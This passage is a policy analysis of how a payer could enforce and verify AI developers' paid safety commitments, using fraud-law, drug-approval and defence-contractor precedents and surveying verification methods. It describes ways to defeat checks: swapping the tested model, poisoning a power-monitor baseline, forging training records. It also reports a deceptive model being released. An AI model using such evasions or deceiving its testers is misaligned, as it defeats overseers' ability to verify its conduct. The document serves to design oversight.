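Private citizens can sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains that a whistleblower must first notify the government, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, with a lower maximum if the government joins. In the invented deal, this could be $45 million to $90 million, which might persuade even an employee with valuable shares in the developer to come forward. But OpenAI's safety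 researchers could not have sued this way over the 20 percent pledge, because the government hadn't paid for it.

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the Act in the 2025 fiscal year, and the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments that year totaled more than $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.7 billion came from health care. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Cybersecurity settlements brought in just over $52 million, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). This was less than 1 percent of the total,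 but three times as much as the year before.

The whistleblower suits may not survive in their present form. Some defendants argue that the Constitution doesn't let private people enforce the law with so little presidential control. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that on 1 September a federal appeals court rejected one version of this argument, that whistleblowers are improperly appointed government officers. The court sent the other versions back to the lower court, and three Supreme Court justices have suggested examining them more closely.

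### The breach has to matter

The Supreme Court limited the Act in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). The parents of a patient who had died sued a healthcare company. Many of its staff lacked the required qualifications, and it had billed the government for their services without saying so. The Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out. According to Willamette Law Online's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), liability depends on whether the government would in fact have refused to pay if it had known, not on whether the rules call a requirement a condition of payment.

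The law professor Ronald Mann describes the Court's examples in *Opinion analysis*. If a contract requires American-made staplers and the government knowingly pays for foreign ones, a supplier that didn't disclose that its staplers were foreign has probably not committed fraud. But a requirement that guns shoot can matter even if nobody wrote it down as a condition of payment.

This makes leniency risky for the payer. Massachusetts had investigated the healthcare company, imposed a nominal fine, required better training, and kept the contract. Mann thought this gave the company a strong chance of winning, although an appeals court let the parents' case continue later that year. If a government learns that one AI developer skipped a test and pays anyway, another developer that hides a skipped test can argue that the government doesn't care about the test. The payer would do better to pick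 a few conditions and enforce them every time, because labelling every clause essential won't help.

### Contractors that overstated their security

The closest precedent for false claims about AI safety comes from defence contractors. Those that handle sensitive information must follow a government list of security controls and report their own compliance scores, on a scale from −203 to 110. A developer that a government paid to protect its model weights might well make the same kind of claim.

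In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its contracting affiliate reported a score of 98. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* says the government alleged that this score described a "fictitious" environment rather than any real system used for the contracts. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had no antivirus software until December 2021. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the government quoted a 2019 email calling such software a "nonstarter".

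Two senior members of the university's cybersecurity compliance team exposed this by suing in 2022. The Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against Georgia Institute of Technology* describes the case as the first the government litigated under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Georgia Tech denied the allegations but settled for $875,000 in September 2025, and the whistleblowers received $201,250. No court ruled on the allegations.

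LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors examined its systems in 2024 and scored them at −170. The company settled in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. No whistleblower was involved, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

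In the Honeywell case, a former employee sued in March 2022. The government alleged that two of the company's networks had not met the required controls for more than three years while the company billed for its work. Honeywell Aerospace paid $2.04 million without admitting liability, and the whistleblower received $375,823.

Insiders exposed two of these cases, and a government inspection exposed the third. The reported scores of 98 and 110 showed no sign of trouble. The LOGZONE case is encouraging for a payer that can afford its own inspectors, because it shows that inspectors can uncover a false claim without an informant.

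The penalties were modest, with Honeywell and Georgia Tech each paying about twice the sum that their settlements called restitution, rather than three times. Georgia Tech's restitution of $437,500 was about 1.5 percent of the more than $30 million it had received under the two contracts, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025). The Justice Department didn't explain the amount. It may have been low because the government still got the research it had ordered, and security was only one condition of the contract. A developer that was paid specifically for safety work and didn't do it couldn't argue that the payer still got what it ordered. The settlement also didn't require Georgia Tech to improve its security, and a payer worried about AI would probably want improvements more than the money.

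The Georgia Tech whistleblower case took three years and the Honeywell case more than four. By then, an AI developer would have replaced its models several times. The government also had an unusually clear standard to enforce. An inspector can check a laptop for antivirus software, but few parts of AI safety have an agreed list of controls.

### When the reward comes first

Drug companies sometimes get their reward years before they prove that a drug helps patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign that it will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. In return, the company promises to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit, and it can sell the drug in the meantime.

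According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. By May 2022, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Four had trials 5 to almost 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

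Most of the 104 unfinished trials were not yet due, so they don't count as broken commitments. Some delays also have innocent causes. BioPharma Dive reported that changes in standard treatment and in drug ownership were among the main ones. But a company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry its trial, especially if it suspects the trial will fail.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011. The promised trial was nearly four times larger than the original one and showed no benefit, according to the FDA. The agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, held in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, as The Hospitalist reported. Makena had been on sale for 12 years. Its sales peaked at $387 million in 2017, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm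 birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. The withdrawal ended the company's future sales but did not recover the money already spent on the drug.

The FDA seldom has to withdraw a drug's approval itself. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* reports that the agency has largely relied on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily after a failed trial. About 13 percent of accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal by 2022.

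Congress changed the withdrawal procedures on 29 December 2022, but not for cases already under way, such as the FDA's case against Makena. The FDA has since used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a cancer drug, according to AJMC (2025). The law also lets the agency require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval.

A payer could go further with an AI developer and make an early reward expire on a fixed date unless the developer has proved that it did the work, so that it would lose money by delaying. This is harder with medicines, because patients could lose a drug that works when its trial is merely late. But an AI developer that loses a tax break for a few months can get it back once it produces the proof.

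### Automatic clawbacks

AI Now wants to remove the payer's discretion. Its proposal covers all federal help for AI and data centre companies, including grants, loans, tax breaks and faster permits. A company that broke a condition would automatically have to repay in proportion to the shortfall, so one that promised 100 jobs and created 80 would presumably repay a fifth of the assistance. After repeated failures, it would lose the assistance, repay with interest and become ineligible for more. Enforcement would extend to the parent company, so it could not avoid the penalties by putting the project in a subsidiary.

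AI Now would check promised jobs against the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, and energy costs against audited utility bills, rather than accept self-attestation as proof. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), the law professor Andrew Leahey also calls for clawbacks when promised jobs or local benefits don't appear.

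These proposals concern jobs, energy and water, which are easier to measure than safety. Wage records are useful because employers already have to file them for another purpose. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer are its electricity and cloud bills. These could help a payer check a promised share of computing power, but not whether the developer ran a test properly.

Proportional repayment also suits safety work poorly. A developer that skipped the tests on three of 12 models would return a quarter of the payment for testing, even if those three were its most powerful models. A promise to withhold a dangerous model can't sensibly be divided into fractions. And a developer that only has to return what it didn't earn has little to lose by trying to cheat.

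An automatic rule would apply even when a finding was mistaken, and no official could consider the developer's explanation. A developer that had done the work but lost the documents, as some doctors in the Medicare audit may have, would still have to repay. Fear of such mistakes would discourage some applicants, especially small research groups, so the programme might end up funding the applicants that needed the money least.

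An automatic rule would not prevent disputes either, because it fixes the consequence of a breach but someone still has to decide whether there was one. A developer with more to lose would contest that decision harder and would bargain for vaguer conditions before signing.

A payer could keep most of the benefit of automatic clawbacks by allowing a quick appeal to someone outside the agency, limited to whether the finding that the work was not done was correct. It could also hold back part of each payment until after the check, so that it had less to recover. Automatic clawbacks would then work well for commitments that can be checked against outside records.

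### Why payers let breaches go

The payer often needs the recipient, which makes it hard to be strict. The Commerce Department dropped Intel's remaining milestones, and Massachusetts kept its healthcare contractor. A government that uses a developer's models in its own offices, or sees the developer as its best hope against a foreign rival, would find it just as hard. Being strict would also require the officials who chose the developer to admit they had chosen badly.

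Vague terms give the payer another reason to hesitate. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher describes several disputes. In one, OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026 that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require extra safeguards for such a model, but the company said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear.

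Even a precise number may not settle whether a developer broke its commitment. xAI's policy ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Nobody had paid for either commitment, but a paid developer could raise the same defences. And if a term has two plausible readings, a government would struggle to prove under the False Claims Act that the developer knew its claim was false.

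### When the promise changes first

A developer can also avoid breaching a promise by changing it before having to keep it. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. It removed that commitment in February 2026.

Gallagher, who is critical of the change, reports the company's reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

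Nobody had paid Anthropic for the pledge, so no payer could object or ask for a refund. An auditor who compared the company's March conduct with its March policy could have found full compliance, even though the promise was weaker than in January. To guard against this, a payer could attach a dated copy of the policy to the contract and end the reward if the developer weakened the policy.

The contract should also identify the right document. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to serve as the safety framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow, instead of submitting its scaling policy. The separate document attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. SB 53 also limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year when Gallagher was writing, so it would have earned that much in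 about half an hour.

Karnofsky's point also applies to payers. The more a developer loses by admitting that a model is dangerous, the more it wants to conclude that the model is safe. A contract with a large penalty would increase that pressure, so someone other than the developer should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Kaplan's objection is another reason for a payer to sign up several competitors at once.

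### What repayment cannot repair

Returning the money puts the payer roughly where it started, but it may do nothing for anyone the developer has harmed. If an untested model helps criminals cause $10 billion of damage, even the full $300 million in triple damages would cover only 3 percent of it, and that money would go to the government and the whistleblower, not to the victims. The victims would have to sue separately; the Honeywell agreement, for example, doesn't settle their claims. If the developer's reward was protection from such lawsuits, the victims might not be able to sue unless the law cancelled the protection for developers that obtained it by lying.

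Some harms are also permanent. The FDA could stop new prescriptions of Makena, but women had already taken it for 12 years without proof that it worked. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. If a test is meant to prevent harms like these, the payer should demand the results before release, while the developer can still withhold the model.

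## Which safety practices can be verified afterwards, and which cannot?

A payer can withhold or recover money only if it can find out that the developer broke its promise. An accountant could check some promises in a week, but nobody could check others even with unrestricted access to the developer's premises. Whether a promise can be checked depends mostly on what evidence the work leaves behind, who holds it, and how easily they could fake it.

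### Seven kinds of commitment

Publishing a policy is the easiest commitment to check, because anyone can read the document and keep a dated copy. If the developer later changes the wording and denies it, the saved copies will show the change. A promise to follow the policy is harder to check because it consists of many smaller promises, each only as easy to check as the practice it describes.

Spending on safety leaves records with banks, suppliers and cloud companies as well as with the developer. To measure computing, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies a chip's top speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. A thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of top speed for a week, do about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If the developer reports 80 percent instead, the computing it spent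 on safety appears to double, which is another reason to count chip-hours. Even with chip-hours, the simplest way to cheat is to label ordinary work as safety research.

The best evidence that a developer ran a named test is the tested model itself, but the verifier also has to know that customers got the same version. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that hostile testing can't establish this. The verifier needs to compare digital fingerprints of the tested weights and the weights customers use.

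The developer holds nearly all the evidence about the security of its model weights, such as access lists, network settings and records of who copied what. The payer can hire people to attempt a break-in, which shows how good the defences were at the time. But the developer might tighten security beforehand, or show inspectors a well-guarded server while another copy is on an engineer's machine. A year without a known theft is weak evidence of good security, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest getting information from employees, most of whom would know whether they have to follow security rules in practice when those rules affect their daily work.

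Monitoring produces alerts and records of how staff responded. The payer can also test the monitoring by using ordinary accounts to send requests that should trigger alerts, then later asking to see those alerts. If the payer sends 20 such requests, monitoring that misses one in five has about a 1 percent chance of catching them all. Volunteer computing projects have reduced errors in a similar way, by mixing in tasks with known answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers using protected hardware to prove that a safeguard program ran. Such a proof would not show that the program catches much misuse, or that anyone reads its alerts.

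A promise not to release a model is easy to check if "release" means a public launch, but not if the promise also covers internal use. A promise not to train a model is much harder to check, because the verifier has to account for every chip that could have been used.

Finally, a developer might promise to do any of these things well. A team that searches hard for dangerous abilities and a team that does the minimum can write reports of the same length. The verifier then depends on people who know enough to judge the work, many of whom work for the developer or its rivals.

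| Commitment | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it | Easy way to fake it | Verifiable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Dated copy | Everyone | Edit it later | Yes |
| Spend money or computing power on safety | Accounts, bills, chip logs | Developer, suppliers, cloud companies | Relabel ordinary work | The amount, but the purpose only partly |
| Run a named test before release | Raw results and the exact model | Developer, any outside tester | Test a different version | Yes, if the developer kept the model |
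| Secure model weights | Settings, access records, attempted break-ins, interviews | Mostly the developer | Tidy up before the inspection | Partly, and mainly for the days inspected |
| Monitor use | Alerts, follow-up notes, planted requests | Developer and payer | Leave alerts unread | Mostly, for the kinds of misuse the payer planted |
| Not release a model | Launches, test results, access records for the weights | The public and the developer | Use it privately or rename it | Public release yes, private use rarely |
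| Not train a model | An account of all computing power | Developer, cloud companies | Use undeclared chips | Not yet, against a determined cheat |
| Do any of these well | Expert judgement | People who know the work | Write impressive paperwork | No, though experts can give an opinion |

### Verdicts on the $100 million deal

Suppose the invented deal has run for two years and the developer has cooperated fully.

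For (a), the logs show that safety teams used 11 percent of the developer's chip-hours, so it seems to have beaten its 10 percent target. A review panel then examines the projects and accepts only 85 percent of those hours as safety research. That lowers the share to about 9.4 percent, which means the developer has broken its promise. A more generous panel that accepted 95 percent would have put the share at about 10.5 percent and passed the developer. The payer could reduce this problem by choosing the panel before signing and having it classify each project at the start, before anyone knows how close the final total will be.

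The tests in (b) are the easiest part of the deal to verify, as long as the contract makes the developer keep every released version. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. The verifier can repeat the tests on any version and conclude with some confidence that the developer ran them, but not that the tests measure the right dangers.

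Sound evidence for (b) is also enough to verify the public half of (c), because anyone can see which models the developer launched. To check whether the developer's engineers used a failed model in their own work, the verifier would need records of everyone who loaded its weights, and would have to trust that no other copy existed. A payer that cares about internal use should require those records in the contract. Otherwise, it should describe the commitment as a promise not to launch, and pay accordingly.

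### Logs that reveal tampering

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen this kind of evidence, mostly for governments that want to check each other's AI projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used, although physical access for inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. Tamper-evident logs do not need years of research, because they use standard cryptography and require no special chips.

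The software fingerprints each log entry and includes that fingerprint in the next entry. Every day the developer sends the newest fingerprint to the payer. If someone then changes or deletes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes too, and the log no longer matches the fingerprints the payer received.

A chained log, like a single fingerprinted file, can still contain entries that were false when written. Outside devices could make false entries riskier to write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, as raw evidence of how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues also consider devices that intercept data travelling between the chips, which would reveal more, but the most thorough version requires manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. The verifier would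 also need the key to any encrypted data.

### Tests inside protected hardware

An ordinary test report requires the payer to trust whoever ran the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, replace some of that trust with confidential computing. The test runs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area of a computer that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Their method works as follows:

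1. The auditor and the regulator (here, the payer) agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The sealed area starts up, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software inside.
3. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends in its encrypted model and the auditor its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets.
4. The program runs the test and releases only an overall result.
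5. The chip signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of that model and that test, and the record goes into a public register.
6. When customers later use the model, it runs in another sealed area, which refuses to load a model with a different fingerprint.

This would make it much harder to test one model and sell another. The developer could still run the test privately many times before submitting a model, so the payer should keep the questions secret.

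The prototype worked on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version using suitable AI chips could cut this to about five times the ordinary cost. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the prototype, and it scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version. A signed result for a compressed model therefore only approximates the result for the model on sale.

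Larger models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), relying on an earlier report, says that protected computing on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

A developer that owns the machines may also be able to tamper with them. Schnabl and colleagues count on encrypted memory to defeat physical attacks, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that these sealed areas are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the machine. A cloud customer can rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but a payer can't rely on the developer it is checking to do so, so the test should take place on someone else's premises. Even there, the chips may have flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in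 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these security features.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI yet offered the proof described in step 6 through the interfaces that businesses use to reach their models. It estimates that companies could offer it within two or three years if a regulator required them to. Until they do, a payer has to keep retesting the live service to notice whether the model has changed since the check, and may still miss a small change.

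### Accounting for all the computing power

A developer can try to show that it did not train a forbidden model by accounting for what all its chips were doing instead. Inspectors first count the chips in each declared data centre. The developer keeps a register of every job, and the verifier checks it by rerunning a random sample of jobs to see whether they give the recorded results, and by comparing the register with physical measurements such as power use. The verifier then subtracts the chip-hours it has verified from the total. If too few remain for the forbidden training, the developer passes.

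Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the verifier can account for 97 percent of their time over a year. The other 3 percent equals 3,000 chips running all year, enough for a substantial training run. A 3 percent error in the total hardly matters for commitment (a), because it would move a 10 percent share by only about 0.3 percentage points. Computing accounts are therefore much better at confirming that a developer used roughly the promised amount than at proving that it did nothing else.

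Two experiments in late 2026 tested whether electrical measurements could help verify what a chip was used for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and recorded its current while it was idle or answering requests. A program learned these normal patterns and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

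But adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of normal work that set the alarm threshold stopped the program from detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. The added training came to 90 seconds in about half an hour of recordings, and the program gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording of normal work as carefully as the monitoring that follows.

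Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for AI training in the power supply of a whole data centre, where large training runs cause a regular rise and fall about once a second. Their method caught at least 96 percent of runs that the operator didn't try to hide. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small trials, disguised runs also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power for the model to learn the same amount.

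These are promising results, but Kimpson used a single chip and a small model, and the data-centre study used simulated power readings.

Metering declared data centres also doesn't reveal undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. A developer could also rent chips in someone else's large data centre, and satellite images would not identify the tenant.

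Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe requires special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate, jointly checked data centre for confidential analysis.

### Proof that a training run produced a model

A developer might be paid to train a model in a particular way, for example without data on dangerous viruses. To prove that it did, it can save copies of the weights at regular intervals, together with the code and data it used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the next copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that repeating every interval would take as much computing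 power as the original run.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer faked 50. If the verifier repeats 20 of them, it has more than a one in three chance of missing every fake. If it repeats 100, the chance falls below 1 percent, but the check takes a tenth as much computation as the training.

Repeating an honest training run doesn't reproduce it exactly, because different chips give slightly different results. The verifier therefore has to accept near matches, which a forger can exploit. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later research found ways to forge records that pass an early version of this check, using fewer resources than honest training would need. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added defences against the attacks published by then, but described its own methods as "not provably robust".

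*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random repeats with a signed log of every training step. The log includes a compact summary of the weights, designed to catch cheating even if only a few weights are changed. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by up to 19 percent and used up to 11 percent more memory. Its mathematical guarantees assume secure attestation, but the practical version relies on disguised software that the developer supposedly can't copy or alter. Skilled attackers should test that assumption before a payer stakes $100 million on the result.

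Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust such software, but *OVIG* (2026) describes them as still computationally demanding and hard to use for training large models. Proving that one training run produced a model also does not show what else the developer trained.

### What consent makes easier

The three studies of agreements between states assume difficult conditions for verification. Baker and colleagues, for example, want methods that work against governments determined to hide violations. A developer that accepts money can agree to much more than a rival government would. The payer can put inspectors in the building, choose where a test runs, and treat missing evidence as a failure. Courts can enforce the contract, and the developer can turn down the deal if it finds the terms too intrusive.

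The claims are often narrower too. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier can skip or simplify some of the work if it only wants to confirm how someone used computing power, without ruling out every other use. The developer in the invented deal doesn't have to prove that it has no secret data centre in order to show that it tested 12 released models.

Consent doesn't make the chips more secure or the science better. It also covers only the people who gave it, so a foreign cloud company that never signed the contract may refuse to open its records. A grants office has no intelligence service to look for what the developer left out. Payment also gives the developer a financial reason to exaggerate what it did.

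### Employees as evidence

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the most readily available methods, because they don't depend on new technology. They also apply to every kind of commitment in the table. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models, which means many people could notice if something was wrong.

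Employees can report a false claim only if they know what their employer claimed. Baker and colleagues would therefore let them see some of its statements to the verifier in confidence. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for a company to stop employees from speaking, and anonymous channels and rewards would encourage people to come forward. The verifier could also interview employees separately about the same events. Engineers who really ran a week of tests will remember some of the same crashes and arguments, details that people inventing a story would have to rehearse.

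Employees are more likely to expose a broken commitment when more of them know about it. If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that it comes out is 92 percent when 50 people know and 14 percent when three do. Employees are therefore a good source of evidence about things that many of them see, such as whether safety teams get their computing power or whether security rules are followed. They are a weaker source on a failed test that two managers and an engineer agreed to hide. The company can also limit such a secret to people it trusts.

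A report can be mistaken or malicious, so the verifier should treat it as a reason to look at particular records. Silence is harder to interpret. It is reassuring if many people knew the facts and could speak safely, but not if speaking would have lost them valuable shares. Baker and colleagues add that this method may weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will be able to notice a violation.

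### Where the evidence runs out

A developer can prove with a single record that it ran a test, but not that it never used a model. The payer can make non-use easier to verify by asking for an action that leaves evidence. For instance, the developer could encrypt a failed model so that opening it requires two keys, and give one to the payer. The verifier can then check that the encrypted file still exists and that nobody has asked the payer for its key. The developer could still cheat by keeping an unencrypted copy, but it would have to hide that copy from its own staff and keep it out of its access records.

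Some evidence can't be created later. Nobody can measure last year's power use at a rack that had no meter, or repeat a training interval from a copy that the developer deleted. The payer therefore has to decide before the work begins what it will want to know. For the invented deal, it would need at least the chip logs, every test run, each released version and the written decision on each failed model.

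The developer also knows more than the verifier about where to look. It knows which test its model barely passed and which projects were labelled generously. Someone who has never trained a large model may not realise that an unusually short log is suspicious. The payer can hire people who used to work for developers, or offer a reward to anyone who shows that a developer was wrongly passed. Baker and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might eventually act as auditors because, unlike people, they could have their memories wiped after reading confidential files. But the payer would have to trust the auditing system, and the companies best able to build one may be those it wants to audit.

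Good faith is even harder to verify, because it depends on why people acted as they did. A team might choose a weak test because it knew of nothing better, or because it knew the model would pass. Messages written at the time may reveal the reason, but people who know an auditor will read their messages can learn to write them carefully. A payer would do better to promise money for specific actions and use evidence of bad faith only to decide whether to pursue a fraud case.

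### Can safety cases make quality assessable?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A developer might claim that releasing a model won't enable amateurs to carry out serious cyberattacks. It could support this with four smaller claims:

- The model's safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests.
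- People who get past the safeguards gain little that they couldn't find elsewhere.
- Monitoring catches repeated attempts within a day.
- The testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

Supporters of safety cases can reasonably object to the last row of the table, arguing that "Did the developer do good work?" seems unanswerable only because it is so broad. A safety case breaks it into questions that experts can investigate, and careless work shows up as unsupported claims. A payer could then reward developers for good arguments instead of counting tests and chip-hours.

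Reviewers can check parts of a safety case afterwards. They can measure how often the safeguards work and plant requests to test the monitoring. If they reject the overall claim, they can identify the part that failed, so the developer knows what to fix. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that behavioural tests can show that a model has no hidden objectives, but they accept safety cases as legitimate evidence for narrower claims with moderate consequences.

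But some of the four claims are harder to check than others. Asking whether the testers tried hard enough raises the original question about quality again, on a smaller scale. Even if reviewers are 95 percent sure of each claim, they should be only about 81 percent sure that all four are true, assuming the claims are independent. They might also overlook a danger that the developer left out of the argument, such as criminals stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

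Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from observation to conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, but a neat diagram can make it look stronger than it is, especially to an official with a deadline for deciding whether to release the money. Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before dangerous development went ahead. In their analysis they used limits on computing power instead, because the field didn't yet understand AI safety well enough.

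A payer can still use safety cases without treating approval as proof. It could pay a developer to deliver one before release, publish as much of it as security allows, and answer each of the reviewers' objections within a month. An outsider can check whether the developer did these things. Paying only if the reviewers are persuaded would reward developers for persuasive writing and for finding agreeable reviewers.

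The payer could also test how reliable such judgements are by giving the same safety cases to two panels that don't communicate. If the panels often reach opposite conclusions, their verdicts are too unreliable to justify taking back $100 million. Frequent agreement would be some evidence of reliability, but panels with the same training and blind spots could both be wrong.
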